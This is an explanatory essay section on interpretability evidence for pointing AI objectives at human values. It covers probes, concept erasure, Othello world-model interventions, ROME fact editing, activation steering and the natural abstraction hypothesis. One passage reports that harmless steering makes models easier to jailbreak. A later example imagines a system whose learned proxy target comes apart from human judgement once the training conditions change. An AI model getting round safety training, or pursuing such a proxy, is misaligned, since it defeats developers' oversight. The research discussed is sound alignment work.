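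*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that explanations can score well even for features extracted from models with random weights. The test data may also contain clues that let a scorer do well without the explanation, in which case a high score is not evidence that the explanation is right. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies such shortcuts by comparing two versions of a small model trained to predict which words activate a feature, one given the explanation and one trained with it left blank.

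### How selection changes the weight of an example

A likelihood ratio shows how much an example should change someone's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if another is true. Suppose that either 76% of the layer's 2,560 neurons are interpretable or only 1% are:

| Evidence | Probability if 76% are interpretable | Probability if 1% are | Likelihood ratio |
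| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One neuron, drawn at random, is interpretable | 0.76 | 0.01 | 76 |
| A search of the whole layer finds at least one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A search of the whole layer finds at least 20 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.1 |

Someone who initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely should be almost 99% sure of the first after seeing one randomly drawn neuron that is interpretable. They should learn practically nothing from an interpretable neuron that researchers found by searching, and very little even from 20, because the search would almost certainly have succeeded under either hypothesis.

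Selection matters much less for other claims. A single well-tested neuron that responds to one subject in photographs, drawings and written words is enough to refute the claim that no network has such a neuron, however the researchers found it.

Researchers can restore much of an example's value as evidence by saying how they chose it. McGrath and colleagues did this for the positions with a queen to capture. They said they used the first combination they tried and did not adjust the cutoff for outliers. They also published probe results for all the concepts, including those they could not decode, and found similar results in a second training run.

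Findings are selected again when other people cite them. A writer with room for one example will probably choose the Spider-Man neuron over one of the three neurons that Goh's team could not interpret, and is even less likely to mention a network in which nobody found anything striking. If only one network in ten contained such memorable neurons, researchers who examined 30 networks would still have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of finding at least one to cite. McGrath and colleagues also cite CLIP, along with single neurons for mountain tops and snow, but they ask whether such findings generalise and give this as a reason for testing AlphaZero.

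Even a perfectly random sample of neurons would not show how often a network represents a chosen concept in a usable form, which is the figure that matters most for value pointing. Goh's team found a readable meaning in about three-quarters of the neurons they sampled, but most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. McGrath's team came closer to what is needed by starting with a list of about 200 concepts and testing for each one. But programmers had already written every concept on that list as an exact function, and the reason for pointing at human values is that nobody knows how to write them that way.

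## Whether a network uses the concepts found in it

Accurately labeling a neuron or direction does not show that the rest of the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares language models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as tense or whether the subject is singular or plural, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. A model can apparently encode tense in its activations even when tense does not affect its answers.

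### Erasing a concept from the activations

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers can remove it and see what happens to the output. In the toy layer of three neurons, the direction *d* = (1, 3, −3) picked out trees. The simplest way to erase it is to subtract the part of the activations *x* that lies along *d*:

*x*′ = *x* − [(*x*·*d*) / (*d*·*d*)] *d*

For the oak, *x* is (4, 3, 0), the weighted sum *x*·*d* is 13 and *d*·*d* is 19. The new activations are about (3.32, 0.95, 2.05). The weighted sum is now zero for the oak and every other photograph. If the network gets worse at its task, it may have been using the direction.

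Erasing a concept may also cause unrelated damage. Suppose the next layer reads only the leaf neuron and doesn't use the tree concept. Erasing that concept still lowers the layer's input for the oak from 4 to 3.32, which could change its output. Researchers therefore check that erasing the concept does more damage than erasing random directions.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether language models use a concept by erasing information such as parts of speech and measuring the effect on word prediction. It concludes that a high probe score does not mean the model uses the information. The result depends on erasing the concept without disturbing other information, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that an older method, INLP, was not precise enough. In two of three cases, erasing random directions affected the model's main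 task more than erasing the concept with INLP did. This did not happen with two more precise methods.

Changing the input seems more natural than changing the activations, but it often changes several concepts at once, as with the pinned queen that cannot escape capture without exposing its king to check. If AlphaZero then preferred a different move, either change could be the reason. Changing the activations might separate the two concepts, but as McGrath and colleagues point out, it would show whether the network uses the concept, not what the network would do if the position were different.

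### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues, who found the airplane unit, also measured how much their scene classifier relied on each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They set a unit's output to zero, left everything else alone, and tested how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing would give 50% on this test. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal did the most damage matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger removals gave these results:

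| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy at naming all 365 kinds of scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network therefore recognised ski resorts almost entirely through 20 units, and removing them had little effect on how well it recognised other scenes. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. The researchers ranked the units using training pictures and measured accuracy on different ones, so the units were not chosen to fit the test pictures.

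This is good evidence that the units matter, but not that their labels are correct. If the "snow" unit really responded to any large white area, removing it might harm the network's performance just as much.

Turning units on shows a little more about how the network uses them. In the network that generates images of churches, Bau and colleagues activated 20 door units at chosen locations. Doors appeared where they made sense, such as in place of a window, and their size and style depended on the location. Activating the same units on a tree or in the sky produced no door. Later layers evidently combined the door signal with the surroundings instead of adding the same door wherever the units were active.

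Goh and colleagues' blank-image check on CLIP's emotion neurons is weaker evidence. They picked each neuron for having the largest weight in their formula for the match with an emotion word, so the improved match mainly confirmed that the formula was a fair approximation.

### Testing whether a Hex player acts on its concepts

A behavioural test puts a system in a situation where it succeeds only if it applies the concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues combined such tests with probes on an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game where each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. They tested nine concepts that players learn. One is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

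The researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes and 100 per concept for the behavioural tests. In most of the behavioural tests, the agent would win if it made the expected reply and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for bridges and the other connecting patterns. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. It wasted a move on a dead cell in 25% of those tests, and dead cells were also harder to detect with the probes. An agent rewarded only for winning loses nothing by playing a pointless move in a won game, so it has little incentive to learn this concept well.

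The agent's play began to improve before the probe scores did. Lovering's team thinks the tree search found the concepts first and the network learned them later, as it was trained to predict the search's moves.

These tests do not establish that the agent uses the representation the probes found, because the researchers never altered that representation or showed that the agent misplays a bridge when it fails to represent one. They also acknowledge that a single rule, to block any chain that is about to win, could explain the correct replies.

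### Changing the board inside an Othello model

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) supplied this missing evidence for another game, Othello. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Changing a single disc can therefore change which moves are legal.

The team trained a small GPT-style model to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as "E3", with no board and no rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the figure was only 0.02% when the team left out every training game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, and tested the model on games it had not seen.

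The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Labeling every square "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Lowest error rate in any layer | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe using a weighted sum | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Probe with an extra layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Both probes beat the constant guess even on the untrained model, which has random weights, so this is another case of a probe recovering information that the network doesn't use. The extra layer helped a great deal only on the trained model, so the probe was probably not computing the board by itself.

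To intervene, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified its state differently. They had to repeat this in each later layer, because otherwise the model restored the original disc from information it had computed earlier. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for those made before the change.

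Another 1,000 tests used positions that no legal game can reach. The average error was even lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 before the change. McGrath and colleagues had feared that altering AlphaZero's activations would make its output meaningless. If that happened in this model, it should have shown up in these tests.

The researchers also changed squares one at a time to see which ones each prediction depended on. In the model trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the predicted move legal.

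Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear, which would mean it was not a simple embedding in Wentworth's sense. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same trained model. Researchers who fail to find a direction may only have looked for the wrong one. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), found that seven other language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board.

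### Editing a fact in a language model

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for individual facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one set of activations from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations must carry information about the answer.

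Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at a single point, in layer 15 at the last word fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts there. They treated a matrix of weights *W* in an MLP layer as a memory that takes in a key *k*, standing for the subject, and returns a value *v*, standing for what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value *v*\* that made the model answer "Paris" and changed the weights to

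*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that ordinary text produces and helps to keep the model's other memories intact. The researchers called this method ROME and tested it on 7,500 false statements:

| | False answer now likelier than the true one | Same, with the prompt reworded | True answer still likelier for similar subjects |
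| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan did not change. The edit affected more than the sentence that the researchers trained on, but less than a change in a person's belief would, because these associations run in one direction. For example, changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer about Seattle's famous landmark, which requires a separate edit.

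### Whether a successful edit shows where something is stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found essentially no relationship between causal tracing results and the success of edits. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. But at the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well in nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. The results were much the same when edits erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it.

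Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to, so an edit in another layer may override the original. They think causal tracing still shows where information flows as the model answers, but that need not be the best place to change the answer.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing but argue that a better account of the mechanism helps. In three newer models, they looked for the layers where the model looks up an athlete's sport and edited only those layers. When they switched from sentence completion to multiple-choice questions, these edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits located in other ways. They also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the rest would come back. As much as 63% of the forgotten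 information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. In the models edited by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so the edits had changed the answer without removing the old fact.

The objection is harder to answer for a broad concept such as truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started from a known method that uses probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and shifts their activations towards truthful answers. This worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located there. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training that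 could adjust every head. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these, editing that head alone was enough, and none of the five had a high probe score. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the concept.

How much this weakens an experiment depends on what the researchers optimised. Wang and Veitch searched for whatever change made the answers truthful, and Meng and colleagues searched for whatever value made the model output "Paris". A flexible enough search will probably succeed in many places, so ROME's results on reworded prompts and similar subjects are better evidence than its result on the edited sentence. Li and colleagues adjusted the Othello model's activations only until the probe's output changed to a different disc. They did not optimise for the right legal moves, so the result is much harder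 to explain as a product of the search. Bau and colleagues switched units off without optimising the activations.

### Steering language models by adding a direction

Editing permanently changes a model's weights, while steering only adds a concept's direction to the model's activations as it runs. In a common version, contrastive activation addition, researchers collect pairs of examples in which one shows some behaviour and the other doesn't. They average the differences between the paired activations to get a direction *d*, then replace the activation *x* with *x* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength.

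Early results caused some optimism, which has since faded. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes steering as not uniformly reliable. Its effect can vary substantially with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer, and can weaken on inputs unlike those used to find the direction.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of this to pairs of examples whose activation differences point in different directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 4) and (1, −4), they are just as long, but their average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.24, so adding the average hardly moves the activations along either difference. In the study, agreement in direction predicted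 whether steering would work, and inconsistent lengths were not the main problem. A broad concept such as kindness might well be a hard case, since being gentle with someone and telling them an unwelcome truth may have little in common inside the model.

Steering can also have unintended effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites one study reporting that harmless steering makes it easier for users to jailbreak models, or get round their safety training, and another reporting that making a conversational agent concise also makes it less expert. Overlapping directions would produce effects like these, because adding one direction also raises the reading on every other that points partly the same way.

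### What interventions add to the case for value pointing

A good intervention shows that a network uses a concept to produce its output. This matters for value pointing because training presumably corrects the concepts that affect a network's output, but not those that a probe can read and the network doesn't use. The Othello model had to keep track of the board accurately to predict legal moves. If a language model's predictions depended on a concept of what people want, training would have some tendency to keep that concept accurate too, at least in the situations covered by its data.

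Developers would still have to decide which part of the model to point at. Li and colleagues had to change the model's representation of the board in several layers, and five separate heads could each make a model more truthful. If an objective refers to one representation of a concept while the model uses another, the two may diverge in new situations. It would also be hard to check that an intervention had changed the right thing. Li and colleagues could compute the exact list of legal moves for every altered Othello board, but there are no equivalent rules for how a model should behave after someone alters its concept of fairness.

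These interventions also do not show a system pursuing a concept. Changing a disc in the Othello model's representation of the board changed the moves it predicted, but the model was not trying to bring about any particular board.

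## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

The findings so far concern particular networks, such as CLIP, AlphaZero and a small Othello model. Value pointing would have to work on systems that nobody has built yet, whose design and training may be quite different. The second step of the argument is supposed to cover those systems too. It is the claim that any capable learner should arrive at concepts close to human ones, which Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis.

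### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), which announced a research project, Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims:

1. The world abstracts well. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains all the information that matters far away from it.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
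3. Many different kinds of learner come to use approximately the same summaries.

Any one of these claims could be false while the others were true. If the claim about people were the only false one, AI systems would share concepts with one another but not with us.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, uses "far away" for things that are causally or conceptually remote as well as physically distant. Physical distance is relative to the size of the system, so "far" might mean a few centimetres for a fly and thousands of kilometres for the sun.

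To put the idea formally, let *X* be the complete low-level state of a system and let *Y* be anything far away from it. Then *f*(*X*) is an abstraction of *X* if, for every such *Y*,

*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Anyone who knows *f*(*X*) can predict *Y* as well as someone who knows everything about *X*. Because *f* depends only on *X*, the same summary has to work for predicting every distant thing.

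For example, a 100-gram steel gear contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and *X* lists the position of each one. Suppose the gear has 20 teeth and drives another gear with 40. If the first gear turns by an angle θ, the second turns by θ × 20/40 in the opposite direction, so a turn of 90° produces a turn of 45°. The angle θ is enough to predict the motion of the second gear, or of a clock hand several gears further on. The atoms also vibrate, and their vibrations mostly, but not completely, cancel out before they can affect the clock hand, so in real systems the equation holds only up to noise.

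Wentworth attributes the loss of so much detail mainly to chaos. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. But any small uncertainty about their positions and speeds grows until an observer knows only those three quantities, which are the ones physicists use to describe a gas.

The right summary of the gear still depends on which distant things matter. Someone holding a thermometer near it needs its temperature, not its angle, and a scrap dealer needs its weight and type of metal. Adding these to the angle gives a handful of numbers instead of 10²⁴, but two learners that need different information might keep different numbers.

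### Unique concepts and useful concepts

The alignment writer John Maxwell distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong or "unique" version, there is one natural set of concepts, and people and AI systems converge on it. In the weaker or "useful" version, there is a limited range of good concepts, and people use some of them. An AI system might use others, but the range is small enough that a broad search of its concepts would probably find some that match ours.

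If the unique version is true, developers working on value pointing only have to find the system's concept. If only the useful version is true, they may find several candidates that agree on most cases and have to choose between them.

Chris Olah has sketched a curve of how easy models might be to interpret as they become more capable, which suggests when to expect their concepts to match ours. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and their versions are muddled. Olah calls this region the "valley of confused abstractions". Models become easier to interpret again as their concepts approach human ones, then harder as they surpass people and develop concepts that people lack. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict the rise in the middle. In its strongest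 form, it would also predict that interpretability doesn't fall again, at least for some subjects.

The curve is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mixed. Cammarata found that an updated Inception v1 had far more readable neurons than the original, which fits the climb out of the valley. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that people understood units in newer image networks slightly less well than those in Inception v1. The curve also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a network's concepts don't match human ones, supporters can say that a weak network is in the valley or that a strong one has moved beyond human concepts. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to say in advance where on the curve a network lies.

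### Features that recur in different networks and in mice

Olah and colleagues proposed a related idea for artificial networks, which they called universality. It holds that different networks form similar features with similar connections between them. Researchers already agreed that the first layer of an image network nearly always learns to detect edges and stripes. The team offered two examples from later layers. Curve detectors respond to a curved line at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The team found both in several networks of different designs, including AlexNet and Inception v1, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

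"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) calls its evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal. It also points out that two features can be highly correlated without being the same. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures.

A stronger test would be to find a feature in an artificial network first and then discover it in a brain. Olah and colleagues said this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Curve detectors could not provide such a test because researchers already knew of them in animals, but some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article in the same series, nobody would have expected these detectors, and one layer of Inception v1 has fifteen of them.

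Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, report something similar in mice. They showed the animals 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of cells in the first visual area of the cortex, and trained a network to predict each cell's response. They then used this network to generate 20 images for each cell. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible, but each had to produce at least 85% of the response predicted for the image that most excited the cell. They showed these images to the same mice and confirmed that the real cells responded strongly.

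Many cells in mouse primary visual cortex responded to a fine texture on one side of their part of the visual field, even if the texture shifted position, but needed a particular coarse pattern in a fixed place on the other side. The researchers note that similar patterns strongly activate some units in artificial networks, and suggest that universal visual representations govern both. The abstract of the version published in 2026, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, does not include this comparison.

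Mice do not learn from captions or category labels, so copying from people cannot explain the resemblance between mice and networks. But almost any animal or machine that sees needs to find the edges of objects, so this resemblance is much less surprising than a shared concept like fairness would be.

Neurons in language models recur less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares five models that differed only in their random starting weights. It correlates every pair of neurons across 100 million word fragments and finds that only 1–5% are universal, meaning that they are consistently active on the same text in different models. The models may have more in common than this, because a concept that one model stores in a single neuron could be a direction across many neurons in another. Even so, someone who found a useful neuron in one model could not count on finding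 a matching neuron in another.

### What varied between CLIP models and between AlphaZero runs

Goh and colleagues found a Trump neuron and an Australia neuron in every version of CLIP they examined, but not every version had a neuron for the United Kingdom. How often a country appears in the data doesn't seem to explain this fully. Where the UK neuron was missing, a broader Europe neuron seemed to cover it. Australia is both a country and a continent, so there are fewer obvious ways to group it with its neighbours. These results fit the useful version of the hypothesis better than the unique one, since all the models grouped places sensibly but not always in the same way.

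AlphaZero's concepts were more stable. When McGrath and colleagues trained it a second time from different random weights, the probes found much the same concepts, in much the same layers and at similar stages of training. But its choice of moves could vary enormously. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, White brings out a bishop on the third move to put pressure on a knight. Four training runs gave these probabilities for Black's two main replies:

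| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Knight to f6, the Berlin defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

McGrath and colleagues were not very surprised, because the two moves are almost equally good in theory. Human players long preferred the pawn move and thought the Berlin defence slightly worse, until Kramnik helped make the Berlin fashionable. Two systems can therefore have nearly the same concepts and still make opposite choices when the options are almost equally good.

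The repeated runs are also a narrow test of the claim that many kinds of learner arrive at the same concepts, because they shared a design, a training method and a set of rules, and differed only in chance events. Hammersborg and Strümke's results for Leela Chess Zero add only a little, because its design is so similar.

### Human data and small worlds

The human concepts in CLIP and AlphaZero may have different explanations. CLIP may have copied its concepts from its captions. Its Trump neuron might recur because a person is a natural unit for any learner, or because captions mention Trump so often. Olah has used the neuron to illustrate universality, but he leans towards the second explanation for why Trump in particular has one. The Daily Dot quotes him saying that "everyone likes to talk about Donald Trump".

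AlphaZero had no human games to copy, but chess is a very simple environment. The board has 64 squares and six kinds of piece, the rules never change, and there is no doubt about who has won. There may be only a few good ways to think about such a game, which people and AlphaZero both found. A commenter on a later essay about the hypothesis contrasts chess with *Age of Empires*, a strategy game that players can break down in many more ways. In that game, the concepts a learner ends up with might depend more on what it learned first.

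The two cases together are better evidence than either alone, because the alternative explanation for one does not apply to the other. But neither is an example of a system that learned about a complicated world without human data and still ended up with human concepts, which would be the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. The mice come closest, but only for early vision.

### Cues that networks use and people ignore

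Image classifiers sometimes rely on different properties of a picture than people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly saw a cat, while standard networks tended to classify it as an elephant.

A possible reply is that the networks had unusually limited experience. People see a moving, three-dimensional world, where the outline of an approaching tiger matters more than the pattern of its fur. The networks were trained only on still photographs, in which texture is often enough to identify an animal, and their design favours small repeating patterns. Geirhos's team found some support for this when they retrained the same type of network on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless,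 and it relied on shape instead. If the reply is right, networks trained on video should also depend less on texture.

More troublingly, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that networks can identify objects by patterns that people cannot see. Earlier work had shown that tiny changes to a picture, almost invisible to people, could make a network confidently misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the team made such changes to a whole set of training pictures and gave each one the label that the network had wrongly chosen, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify what is in a photograph.

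Such patterns also worked for networks with different designs. This is evidence that networks converge, but on something other than human concepts, so it supports the third claim of the hypothesis and counts against the second.

Under Wentworth's definition, faint pixel patterns can be useful for a task without being natural abstractions. An abstraction consists of information that survives noise on its way to distant things, and these patterns would not survive fog, a change of lighting or a few steps back from the object. Training only on clean photographs does not discourage a network from using them. On this view, a system that had to act in the real world would learn to depend on sturdier patterns. But Ilyas and colleagues thought that developers would have to build human assumptions into training to get networks that were both robust and interpretable. More data of the same kind would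 probably not be enough, because the patterns are useful on that data.

### Concepts that differ between cultures

Human brains vary little compared with the range of possible AI systems, so if people divide up the world differently, machines seem less likely to converge on the same concepts. The psychologist Richard Nisbett argues that a sharp distinction between humans and animals made evolution harder to accept in the West than in East Asia. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands picture their canoe as standing still while the islands move past it, which sailors used to charts find very hard to follow.

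Some of these concepts may be poor ones. A sharp line between humans and animals leaves out their common ancestry, so a learner with better evidence would presumably drop it. The canoe example is different because both ways of navigating work. They describe the same relative motion, and someone who knows both can translate between them. The example is a problem for the unique version of the hypothesis but not for the useful version.

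Wentworth replies that concepts depend on experience. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they will soon recognise it as a distinct thing once they arrive somewhere snowy. Wentworth therefore judges whether a concept is natural partly by whether people can pick it up from a few examples, without a definition. This test works better for snow than for ideas that depend on a whole way of life. It also uses human learners, so it cannot show whether a very different mind would pick up the concept as quickly.

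### The theory and its critics

In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's project. They wrote out formal proofs of several of the project's results and criticised its progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

One result, the Telephone Theorem, concerns information that passes through a long chain of steps. In the limit of an infinitely long chain, the only information left is what every step preserves perfectly. The reviewers objected that real chains are finite. If a signal loses 10% of its strength at each step, about 35% is left after 10 steps and 0.003% after 100. The theorem describes the limit, but a learner has to decide what to keep partway along the chain. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than expected.

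The reviewers also objected that the definitions depend on how someone chooses to divide a system into variables. Wentworth replied that physics provides a natural choice, because things mostly affect what is near them, and it would be perverse to define a variable that mixed five distant patches of space. Jenner wasn't convinced, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. That description is reasonable, even though the centre of mass depends on every particle.

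The most important gap for value pointing was that the theory did not cover how a learner encodes its abstractions. Even if a theorem guaranteed that a system had the information in a human concept, the system might store it in a form that nobody could read. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too and was already working on the problem. The reviewers also worried that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after a project meant to lead to them. Wentworth had run some simple checks on small image networks, and preferred to look for the right theory quickly rather than produce results that would satisfy sceptics.

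The project has remained small; *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full-time. *Natural Latents*, a later work from the project by Wentworth and David Lorell, examines when two learners that make the same predictions must also have matching concepts. They prove that the concepts must match for a quantity that meets two conditions: it accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common, and a learner can work it out from any one part. The temperature of a gas roughly qualifies, since a thermometer on either side of the room will show it. The results still hold when the conditions are only approximately true, which partly answers the objection about infinite limits, but they don't show that the things people care about meet the conditions.

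### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Machine-learning researchers reached a similar idea from experiments. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues propose that models become more alike as they learn from more data and for more tasks. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about it both come from the same underlying reality. A model that has to perform many tasks with either must capture more of that reality, so image models and language models should converge.

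Huh and colleagues measured this using pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that an image model treated as most similar, then used a language model to make the same kind of list for its caption. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Better language models matched the image models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is still well above chance, since two random lists of ten from a thousand items would score about 0.01. The researchers left open whether the shortfall from 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

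Later tests have found more agreement. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between the lists of numbers that different text models assign to a passage, without showing it any passage in both forms. This can work only if the models arrange their passages in similar ways. The translations had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the real lists, though they may have lost much detail. Other researchers found high alignment among scientific models that represent molecules as strings of letters, as networks of bonds or as atoms in space. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as their performance improved.

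*An Ontology of Representations* objects that such models are converging on the world as it appears at human scale, through human instruments and theories, rather than on reality itself. The results from chemistry are better evidence than those from text, because an atom's position does not depend on how people write about it. But people still chose which molecules to study and what to measure.

Most of these models also learned by predicting a fixed set of data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its own actions, is more likely to settle on one of several quite different solutions, as AlphaZero did in the Ruy Lopez. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so agreement between models that only predict data may become weaker evidence about the most capable systems.

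### Yudkowsky's worry about alien concepts

Wentworth thinks natural abstraction probably works, while Yudkowsky expects that a powerful AI system's concepts could be thoroughly alien. Discussions of this disagreement sometimes use the extreme example of a system that models the world directly as quantum fields. Like Wentworth's molecular simulation, it predicts what people will do, but nothing in it marks out a person.

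Suppose developers train this system to match a philosopher's judgements. It might succeed by predicting the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, which contain the judgements while the philosopher is there. After the philosopher leaves, the system still has a precise target, but the target no longer has anything to do with philosophy. Training would not have revealed the problem, because the philosopher was always present.

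One critic replied that a system trained to predict books would get a lot of practice at extracting people's opinions from its model of the fields, and that developers could make sure someone was always present. The defender of the example answered that predicting what a person in the room will say is different from working out what an absent person would have approved of.

No real system could simulate the world in this way, because it would need far too much computing power. Limits on computing power are one of the best reasons to expect any learner to use broad concepts like "person" and "company". But these limits loosen as hardware improves, and Wentworth accepts that a system with enough computing power might use concepts too large to fit in a human brain.

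### Convergence that depends on circumstances

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted in May 2026, offers a more cautious account by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both needed to swim fast. But that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which are marine predators without one, evolved a completely different form. Learners may likewise converge on a concept because they face similar data and pressures, and diverge when one of those conditions changes.

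The essay's best example is Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's work on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people do, but a tiny change to the picture can make it label the apple a toaster. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained classifiers on several versions of each picture at once, from sharp to very coarse, and encouraged consistent answers across them. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could understand. For example, turning a cloud into a mountain meant adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow, and turning an elephant into a dinosaur meant colouring it green and giving it spikes. The classifiers came much closer to human concepts, but only after the researchers changed how the classifiers processed images.

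This difference had not shown up on ordinary photographs. The essay warns that a model's concept of goodness might likewise match the human one in nearly every familiar case but differ from it under strong optimisation. There is more reason to expect the match to last if the concept is natural in Wentworth's sense.

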